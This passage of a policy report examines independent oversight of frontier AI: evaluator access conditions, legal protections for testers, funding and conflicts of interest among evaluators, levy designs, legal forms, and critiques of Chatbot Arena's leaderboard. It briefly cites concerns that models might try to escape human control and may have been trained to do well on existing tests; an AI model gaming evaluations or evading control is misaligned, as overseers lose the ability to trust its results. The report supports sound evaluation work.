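In September 2026, after the companies' pledges, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five conditions for evaluators who work inside companies:

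- Evaluators should be independent of the companies and have full control over what they write.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. The company may ask for cuts only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
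- A company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding should survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and others.

OpenAI's pilots meet some of the items on this list. The company admitted four organisations, and Apollo can describe the limits of its work. The clearest gap is that the pilots don't give evaluators the same access as senior staff.

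Retaliation will be harder to prevent, because a company can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly for fear of losing future work. A checklist about the current evaluation would not reveal that fear. Longer agreements would reduce the pressure, as would letting an independent body decide on renewals. A service that also runs tests through public interfaces would have less to lose if a company ended the relationship.

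### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Stolen weights could give criminals or hostile governments a powerful model without its safeguards, and training methods are valuable trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, argues that outside assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and only after showing that they can keep it safe.

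The Frontier Model Forum identifies three purposes for outside assessments: checking a developer's own tests, applying different methods to the same risk, and supplying expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biology. The access given to assessors should fit the purpose. Repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, while reviewing the test's design may require only documents. The Forum sees this work as a complement to internal safety teams, not a replacement for them.

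Tailoring access in this way is sensible, but somebody has to decide what access is necessary. If the developer decides, an evaluator may never learn that a relevant document or model exists. Giving every evaluator full access would be excessive, especially for a small organisation with weak security. An evaluator could instead see a complete index of models, tests and incident reports, and ask for specific items. If the developer refused, an independent mediator could inspect the item and decide whether the evaluator should have it.

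Secure working arrangements can also reduce the conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest lending evaluators monitored computers, having them work on the company's premises, or showing the most sensitive information to only part of the team. The developer should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then prepare its next model for them.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that the developer wants to hide its model and the evaluator wants to hide its held-out questions. Cryptography and specially protected processors could let a test run without either side seeing the other's secrets. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it calls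 double-blind evaluation (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

If this works at full scale, evaluators could run private tests without exposing them on a developer's servers. It would probably help less with interpretability research, where evaluators often need to explore a model before they know what to look for.

### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal powers, but they belong to the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

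According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the Commission's draft rules would define this access more specifically, to cover model weights, the computers that run a model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. If the final rules keep this wording, an expert working for the Commission could have better access than any of OpenAI's invited evaluators. Other outsiders would get no such right. A public service that wants this work should follow the Commission's standards for experts. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on these standards.

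The EU's code of practice covers more outsiders, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose levels of access that would clarify it. They warn that evaluators often receive too little access, information and time to test dangerous abilities rigorously.

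American state law has so far relied more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to report to what extent outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) includes stronger measures that state and federal politicians have proposed, but evaluators cannot rely on these unless they become law.

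The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, provides for independent assessments of those companies.

OpenAI says its pilots fulfil its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. If so, a short project on agreed subjects may be enough to meet them. Desai (2026) alleges in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors, though her company sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules. The main limitation for a public evaluation service is that OpenAI chose its own assessors, and a voluntary accord gives nobody else a legal right to test the company's models.

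Mandatory assessment could also go wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company could, for example, use a narrow audit to deflect questions about risks that the auditor never examined.

### Protection for good-faith testers

An evaluator who tries to get round a model's safeguards may be breaking the developer's terms of service. A dispute over terms of use can end up in court, as CanLII's lawsuit against Caseway showed. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a 2024 report from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, also lists claims for copyright infringement and for circumventing a developer's controls among the risks to researchers.

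Researchers have responded by asking for legal and technical safe harbours for testers who follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue testers, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported both, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Evaluators need both because either a lawsuit or the loss of an account could stop their work.

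The EU's code includes a version of this protection. Signatories promise not to take legal or technical action against chosen evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's policy on disclosing flaws. The promise does not cover people who test without being chosen for the programme.

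Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to adopt similar protections for auditors who follow good practice, with exceptions for serious misconduct. But a developer can waive only its own claims. If an outside evaluator's test broke into another organisation's computers, as some developers' tests did in 2026, that organisation could still sue. A service that runs cyberattack tests therefore needs isolated systems and insurance as well as the developer's permission.

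Until the law is clearer, a public service should get a company's written permission before testing its models' safeguards. The service could negotiate one set of terms for everyone who uses its tools, since an individual researcher is unlikely to have a lawyer. The terms should specify whom to contact about a flaw, how long the company has to respond, and how a tester can appeal an account suspension.

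### Does access produce evidence?

Evaluators can gain access to a model and still learn little about it. After several companies had promised to give outside evaluators access, Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which discusses how to ensure that the results are useful.

Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. She thinks outside groups could usefully check companies' safety claims, but worries that talk of auditing is premature when companies rarely make claims that anyone could clearly verify or disprove.

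*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the competitive pressures on AI developers also shape the tests meant to check them. An independent evaluator that borrows a developer's test may repeat its mistakes, even with full access to the model.

This is a good argument against treating access as an achievement in itself, but it only weakly supports doing without access. Researchers can't find out whether a test works on the strongest models without using them. Holz's example also involves facts that better methods alone could not have supplied, because somebody had to see the companies' records.

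*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what an evaluation measured and what claims the result supports. If a team with three weeks of black-box access to a model finds that it gives no reliable help with cyberattacks, the team has measured what its own testers could get from the model in that time. The result supports a claim about attackers with similar skill and time, but it does not show that the model is safe.

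Before asking for access, an evaluation service should write down the claim it wants to test, the result that would disprove it, and the least access that could produce that result. A request for the logs of one safety test is easier to defend than a general request for openness, and readers can more easily judge a decision to refuse it.

### Who has to prove what?

Critics also object that evaluation regimes put the burden of proof on the public. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it, whereas an AI developer can usually release a model unless somebody else shows that it is dangerous, and the developer may hold the evidence needed to show this.

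Alfour contends in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that work intended to reduce AI's risks has ended up helping AI companies. Torchbearer Community, a group he co-founded, summarises part of his case in *Evaluating AI capabilities*. Even a trustworthy warning matters only if somebody has to act on it, and no meaningful regulation would yet stop a model because of a bad result. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, timing and confidentiality terms.

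A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* replied that critics should point to specific decisions by evaluators rather than to their personal connections. The commenter considered evaluators' fear of losing access to models a stronger criticism. That fear is a reason to secure better terms of access, but it does not show that outside testing is useless.

The objection is right about the law in most places, but even if developers had to prove that their models were safe, somebody independent would still have to check the proof. Poor evaluations could do harm in the meantime, though, if politicians treated them as a reason not to legislate.

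A public service cannot change the burden of proof by itself, but it can avoid making an untested model look like one that passed. In financial auditing, an auditor who cannot get the necessary records may have to qualify the opinion or refuse to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without a good reason. A small evaluation service could start by publishing each access request, its date and the developer's answer beside the test results, and marking the model "not assessed" if the developer refused.

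## Paying for evaluation without giving funders control

A funder that stops paying can do more damage than a developer that refuses access, because it can close the evaluating organisation rather than stop a single evaluation. Funders rarely need to ask for a softer report, since staff may avoid awkward subjects unprompted if a third of next year's income depends on one donor or customer.

Every source of funding raises two questions: who can cut it off, and who picks the evaluator? Legal information institutes mostly face the first question, because a court gains little from choosing where its judgments appear. The second matters more for AI evaluation, because a developer that picks its own evaluator can look for a lenient one.

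### Who pays now

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68 percent of the 519 evaluations it mapped. Other organisations had run about 166, just over two per system card.

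The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Much of the funding came from a small set of charities, companies and governments. The funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers also write the system cards, so a critical study by someone using a public interface would often be missing. When Reuel and colleagues searched more widely, they found more than 200 third-party sources on AI's social impacts alone. Because funding is concentrated, several evaluators could lose income together if one or two funders changed their priorities, though this concentration doesn't prove that funders influenced any result.

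*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, describes how quickly a non-profit's income can fall. Redwood Research, which tests AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. These figures may exaggerate the fall, since charities often record a multi-year grant as income in its first year. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. At that rate of spending, the remaining assets would last a little over two years.

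Governments pay for evaluation through their own institutes and by supporting outsiders. Brundage and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as examples of government evaluators. The UK institute also helps fund METR and has paid Arcadia Impact to maintain Inspect Evals. The European Commission's AI Office pays METR for technical advice. These payments give evaluators some income that developers do not control, but METR says the European contract provides only a small part of its income.

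### How three evaluators support themselves

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, which provided its first large institutional funding, several foundations, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR has never accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it was once open to them within limits.

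However, METR uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for their models, for evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer withdrew them, METR could still pay its staff, but its work could become much more expensive. METR could help readers judge this dependence by publishing what the tokens would have cost at normal prices. Its list of supporters also omits amounts, so readers cannot tell whether one supporter provides most of the money.

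Epoch AI's *Funders* is more detailed, with an entry for each donation of at least $70,000. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $22,732,096. That was nearly as much as it had given over the previous four years. Leaving out one gift listed without an amount, Coefficient Giving's share of the donations since 2022 is

$47.8 million ÷ $50.1 million ≈ 96 percent.

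Epoch AI's listed donations come from about 1.1 effective payers, compared with about six for AustLII in 2024 by the same measure. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder of AI safety work and traces most of its money to one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If they lost interest in evaluation, Epoch AI would need to replace nearly all its large gifts.

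Epoch AI also does paid work for developers. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and audited FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors do not subsidise its clients. It also prefers projects whose results it can publish with full editorial independence. It names these clients but does not disclose how much they paid.

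Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, reasoning that these investments would pay off in the circumstances where its work matters most. The investments also give it a financial interest in the success of an industry whose products it tests.

Transluce does not hold such shares. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Anthropic employees provided 32 percent of Transluce's revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6 percent, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. It had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026, although its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

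| | METR | Epoch AI | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | None | Fees for specific work | None in 2025 |
| Main known support | Foundations, individuals and pooled funds | Coefficient Giving | Donations, including 38% of revenue from employees of two developers |
| What a funder or supplier could threaten | Free model use | Nearly all its large gifts | More than a third of its income, if employees stopped giving |

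OpenAI has chosen Transluce as an assessor, even though Transluce received more than five times as much money from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. This does not mean that Transluce would favour Anthropic, but readers of its work on OpenAI should know that employees of a direct competitor have funded Transluce. Its policy requires it to disclose such funding with its results.

### Questions about independence

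*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that this kind of disclosure is not enough. It maps the connections between AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. In its account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good.

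Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil industry, in which a charity built on oil wealth funded an environmental inspector and hired its staff from oil companies. Registering the inspector as a non-profit would not make it independent. His map shows connections but does not show that they influenced any particular finding, and he invites corrections. His argument is mainly about whether the public has good reason to trust these organisations.

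In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that the same funders support both evaluators and groups lobbying for compulsory evaluations. Opponents can then accuse the lobbyists of creating work for their allies. He suggests that stricter for-profit companies run the tests, while governments or civil society groups with no stake in the testing business decide which tests to order. That would separate the two roles, although a for-profit evaluator would still need repeat customers.

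After the first article, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the standard also covers payments that depend on results and when evaluators should step aside. The Forum is an organisation of evaluators, and one of them, Transluce, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

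Bak-Coleman found several gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left the developer last month, recently advised it or is waiting for a job offer can answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman's examples include an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He links to METR's disclosures as evidence, so METR appears to have told readers about the discussions even though the checklist question did not cover them.

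AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so and only requires disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and its competitor OpenAI later chose Goodfire as an assessor. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Cardiology guideline panels in the United States are stricter about similar ties. Members with links to a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

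Evaluators had answered similar criticism before Bak-Coleman wrote. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported concerns about METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because a lead investigator's husband had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluating models.

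Former employees are worth hiring because they may know where problems are likely to be, but that expertise doesn't justify leaving their recent jobs off a disclosure form. Evaluators could easily fix this part of AEF-1 by asking about the previous four years, current job talks and close relatives. They could also treat money from a competitor the same way as money from the company under evaluation.

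METR has a broader test for conflicts of interest. Its staff consider whether a "reasonable person" outside METR would have "materially less trust" in an assessment after learning all the details. This test covers situations that a checklist would miss, but METR's staff apply it to themselves. A public service could ask an outsider to apply it instead.

Canada's government gives similar advice. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists any potential conflicts of interest among the minimum disclosures. But disclosure leaves readers to decide how much a conflict matters, and it doesn't replace the income that creates the conflict.

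### Donors with shares in AI companies

Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. The sale will make it easier for employees and early investors to donate their wealth from the company. Fortune reported in October that the seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Even a small part of these donations could make evaluators much less dependent on Coefficient Giving.

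However, an evaluator might exchange dependence on one donor for dependence on one share price. Suppose it gets 32 percent of its income from Anthropic's employees, as Transluce did in 2025. If the shares lost half their value and the employees' gifts fell in proportion, the evaluator would lose

0.32 × 0.5 = 16 percent of its income.

The evaluator's own report could lower the value of Anthropic shares, as could other bad news. Twenty donors who all hold those shares are also less independent of one another than they look, because they may all have to cut their gifts at the same time.

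Current disclosure rules will miss some of this money. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave. If a wealthy founder leaves and sets up a foundation, its donations would not count toward that percentage, even if the money came from the same shares. METR's ban also refers to employees. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

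Refusing all such donations would have a drawback too, since it would probably turn away some AI company employees who give because they worry about what their employers are building. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote independent audits. The Decoder reported that the institute raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees who, in Brundage's view, know about the companies' problems and want more accountability.

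To make these gifts safer, an evaluator should ask for several years' money in advance, sell donated shares immediately, and publish the total it receives from everyone whose wealth comes mainly from one developer, including former employees and their foundations. It could also limit that total to perhaps a fifth of its income. Donors who want to support evaluation in general could give to a shared fund that chooses the recipients.

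### Six ways to pay

| Way of paying | Who can stop the money | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The developer | The developer |
| Donations | Each donor | Donors decide whom to support, but developers decide whom to admit |
| Taxes | Politicians | A government institute, or the agency awarding the contract |
| Voluntary industry fund | Each contributing company | The fund |
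| Clearinghouse with opt-in fees | Any company that opts out, and Congress | The clearinghouse |
| Compulsory levy | Legislators | An independent administrator |

**Direct fees** give the developer the most control. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these fees with those that banks paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a bank's securities the top rating, the bank could go to another. Investors trusted the ratings, and many of the highly rated securities collapsed with the housing market.

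Making evaluations compulsory doesn't solve this problem by itself. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. But developers must themselves "annually retain a third party", according to the law as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), so they will still be able to choose a sympathetic auditor.

Developers also choose evaluators under voluntary arrangements. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR was getting employee-like access and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture would also evaluate Anthropic's work. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators should not hold its shares. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks companies to avoid evaluators with which they do other significant business. That condition matters most for large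 consultancies, which may hope to sell other services to the same client.

Direct payment by developers would be safer if someone else chose the auditor. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported Brundage's suggestion that insurers or large business customers could demand audits. An insurer would have good reason to choose a strict auditor, because it could lose money if the auditor missed a serious risk. But if the insurer only required a certificate, the developer could still look for a lenient auditor.

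An evaluator funded by **donations** doesn't have to please the company it tests, but donors have preferences too. Leicht argues that evaluators are under pressure to produce dramatic findings about what models can do, because such findings appeal to the media and company founders. Donors who worry about AI could add to that pressure. A public service could reduce it by choosing its subjects before it asks for money and publishing unexciting results as prominently as dramatic ones.

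Tax funding suits shared tests because everyone benefits from the tests. Esposito and Zhang recommend public institutes similar to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains measurement standards. They also recommend laws that protect these institutes from developers' influence, and programmes that recruit and pay expert evaluators. Government pay is one obstacle to recruitment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff.

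Governments can fund AI evaluations that others develop. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four approaches: a government can write the evaluations itself, work with a contractor, give grants to outsiders, or leave the job to AI companies. Grants would suit a public service best, since its staff could choose the methods. However, a new government could cancel the grants, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow might not welcome bad results.

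**A voluntary industry fund** would separate each developer from its evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so the contributions would have been

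0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million

to

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company's evaluations after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie note that contributions to the fund would be similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

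A developer that helps fund an evaluator could stop contributing after a bad report. If five companies paid equal amounts, one departure would remove a fifth of the income. Collecting the money in advance would partly solve this. Meta did so for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta for further payments.

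In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and choose an auditor for each audit. They want private auditors to do much of the work under government oversight because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

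The clearinghouse would stop participating developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. But a developer that expects a bad report could stay out, unless its customers, insurers or the law required an audit from the clearinghouse.

**A compulsory levy** would remove that choice. Kalkar and colleagues describe how one could work:

1. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified for each kind of work.
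2. A separately governed administrator collects fees from companies in advance.
3. Qualified evaluators submit plans and prices, and the administrator compares prices only among plans that are good enough.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms oversees the assignments. The company can object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of expertise but cannot choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays for completed work, whatever the result. Evaluators earn nothing extra for finding more faults.

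The levy would also fund grants for repeat tests, incident investigations, reusable methods and training for new evaluators. A public service could use these grants to support its shared tests and software, even if it never carried out formal audits. The proposal's four contributors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in expanding this kind of work.

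Most parts of the plan have precedents. American law requires public companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors, although the companies still choose the auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products but cannot hire a different reviewer. Both examples show that companies can pay for scrutiny without controlling all of it, though neither proves that a fund could assign AI evaluators well.

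California passed a law in 2026 to recognise qualified AI evaluators, but it does not require developers to use them. Adding the levy would take further legislation.

### Why the Canadian levy does not transfer

CanLII's levy spreads the cost over thousands of lawyers, and those in British Columbia pay C$50 each. A lawyer who disliked CanLII would save very little by campaigning against it. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, the largest AI developers might each pay $50 million a year. If such a payment became compulsory, a developer that spent $5 million to get it abolished would recover the money in about five weeks.

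Developers would also have much more at stake in what they fund than the lawyers who pay for CanLII. CanLII publishes judgments for lawyers to use and doesn't grade the lawyers themselves, but an AI evaluation fund might pay for a report that damages its largest contributor's reputation or delays one of that company's products.

A lawyer must pay the law society to practise in British Columbia, but a large developer may be able to delay releasing its models in a place that imposes a levy. It could also pay the levy and still refuse evaluators access. The law societies' legal duty to serve the public interest is another protection. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which might seem the closest equivalent in AI, are the developers who would be evaluated.

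### Designing a levy for AI

Businesses that use AI are more like Canada's lawyers than AI developers are, because there are many of them and they could use the evaluation results when choosing a model. Kalkar and colleagues expect these businesses to contribute eventually, but want developers to pay first because developers create many of the risks and profit from the products.

A levy could charge both groups. Suppose a $20 million fund collected half its money from five developers and half from 50,000 businesses. Each developer would pay $2 million and each business $200. If the five developers paid for everything in equal shares, the effective number of payers would be five. Under the mixed levy it would be

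1 / (5 × 0.1²) ≈ 20,

because the businesses' individual shares are too small to affect the result. No developer would provide more than 10 percent of the money. Collecting small payments from so many businesses could be expensive, however, so the levy should use an existing tax or registration system. Developers should not collect it through their customers' bills, because they could then delay the money.

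The law should fix the rate for several years and require payment in advance, so that the fund can continue after an unpopular report without asking anyone for more money. A year's reserve would protect it during the next political argument. Each company's payment should depend on something the company cannot easily change to avoid an evaluation, such as its revenue from AI.

The administrator could choose at random among evaluators with the right expertise and no recent ties to the developer. Random selection would make it harder for a developer to reward a favourable report with another assignment. Evaluators should also have to wait before taking a job with a company they have tested. The law would also need to guarantee evaluators access to the models they are assigned to test.

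A levy like this would still depend on legislators, whom large developers can lobby. Adding funders with different interests might help, because each has a reason to notice if another gains too much influence. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. One committee oversees the institute's research and another reviews the results.

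Until such a levy exists, a public evaluation service will have to combine other sources of money. Government grants and foundations could pay for the shared tests, and businesses that use the results could buy yearly subscriptions for technical support. The service should not charge a developer for a published evaluation of its own models. It could accept developers' money through an independent fund that selects the work and collects several years' contributions in advance. If a developer stopped paying after a bad report, the service would have time to replace the money before it had to cut staff.

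## Choosing a legal form and dividing control

Payment in advance can protect an evaluation service from an unhappy funder, but the service's own board could still change its purpose or sell it. The legal form a builder chooses determines who could make such changes. Chatbot Arena, a free website for comparing AI models, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and by October 2026 it was a company valued at $3.1 billion that sold evaluations to AI developers.

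### Five legal forms

| Form | Who appoints the board | Where the assets go if it closes | Can it be sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University project | It has no board of its own and answers to the university | The university usually keeps them | The university can license or transfer what it owns, and staff can leave to start a company |
| Charity or foundation | Its members, its founders or the existing directors, depending on its rules | Another charity with a similar purpose | It has no shares to buy, but it can sell its assets |
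| Membership consortium | Usually its members, by election | Depends on its rules and tax status; some can pay their members | It has no shares to buy, but members can vote to merge or transfer the work |
| Government body | A minister or senior official | The state | Only if the government decides to |
| Company | Shareholders, with seats often reserved for large investors | Creditors, then shareholders | Yes |

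These are the usual arrangements, and local law or an organisation's own rules can change them.

A university project is the quickest to start because the university already has a payroll, lawyers and servers. But the project can't own property or sign contracts in its own name, and arXiv found that some donors are reluctant to give money to a university.

AustLII kept its university host and added a charity. According to AustLII, the University of Technology Sydney and the University of New South Wales agreed in 2008 to set up the AustLII Foundation as a company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members promise a small sum towards its debts if it closes, and they can't take its profits. Donors can deduct their gifts to the foundation from their taxable income. Australian tax law requires a charity with this tax status to pass any leftover gifts to a similar one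 when it closes.

MLCommons, a membership consortium, launched in December 2020 to run MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. Its first board included people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, as well as a Harvard professor, so some of the companies that entered the tests also helped to govern them. That can work for speed tests, since each company has a reason to challenge a rival's inflated result. It is riskier for safety tests, because every developer on the board might prefer an easier test. A consortium that tests safety should give most of its board seats to people who don't work for AI developers.

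A government body can have tax funding and legal powers, but its priorities can change with its ministers. In late 2025, the international network of government AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Best Practice* describes the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation.

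An asset lock is a rule that keeps an organisation's assets from passing into private hands. Charity law provides one, but it protects the money better than the service. In 2019 the Internet Society, a US non-profit, agreed to sell the registry for .org web addresses to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. The Internet Society would have kept the proceeds, but charities that used .org addresses would have had to deal with a profit-seeking owner. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, blocked the sale in April 2020 after California's attorney general objected. A builder should therefore restrict who may own the service, as well as who may receive the proceeds from selling it.

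### How Chatbot Arena became a company

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time.

Chatbot Arena separated from its original research group, LMSYS, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) explained that a separate website would give the project more independence and help it grow. On 17 April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the founders were starting a company, LMArena. The company promised that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", and admitted that it hadn't fully worked out how to make money.

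Investors provided $450 million in three rounds over the next year and a half (Bloomberg Law, *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup*, 2025; Cooley, *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A*, 2026; *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No paid service yet |
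| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

If each valuation includes the new money, investors bought about 29 percent of the company across the three rounds. UC Investments, which manages the University of California's investments, helped lead the first two. The university that had housed the project therefore gained a financial interest in its commercial success.

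The revenue comes from a service that Arena, as the company now calls itself, launched in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with the site's users. Customers pay by usage, so the income could fall quickly. Still, becoming a company solved Arena's funding problem faster than donations would have. That autumn, the non-profit maintainers of Inspect Evals were raising $50,000 to keep their tests working.

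Arena's investors will probably want to recover their money through a sale or a stock market listing. Arena's promises of neutrality may be sincere, but a new owner could drop them unless they are legally binding.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The most serious criticism of the leaderboard came just as the founders were forming the company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large developers had privately tested many versions of a model and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

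Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured score is partly luck. If the standard error of each score is σ, then

expected best score ≈ true score + mσ,

where m is about 0.6 for two versions and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions would appear about 20 points better than it was.

Singh and colleagues had other complaints. They estimated that Google's models had received 19.2 percent of all the comparison data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent. Training on such data improved performance in an experiment, where increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The organisers had also withdrawn 205 models from comparison without announcing it, and their official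 list of retired models had only 47 entries.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than rival models.

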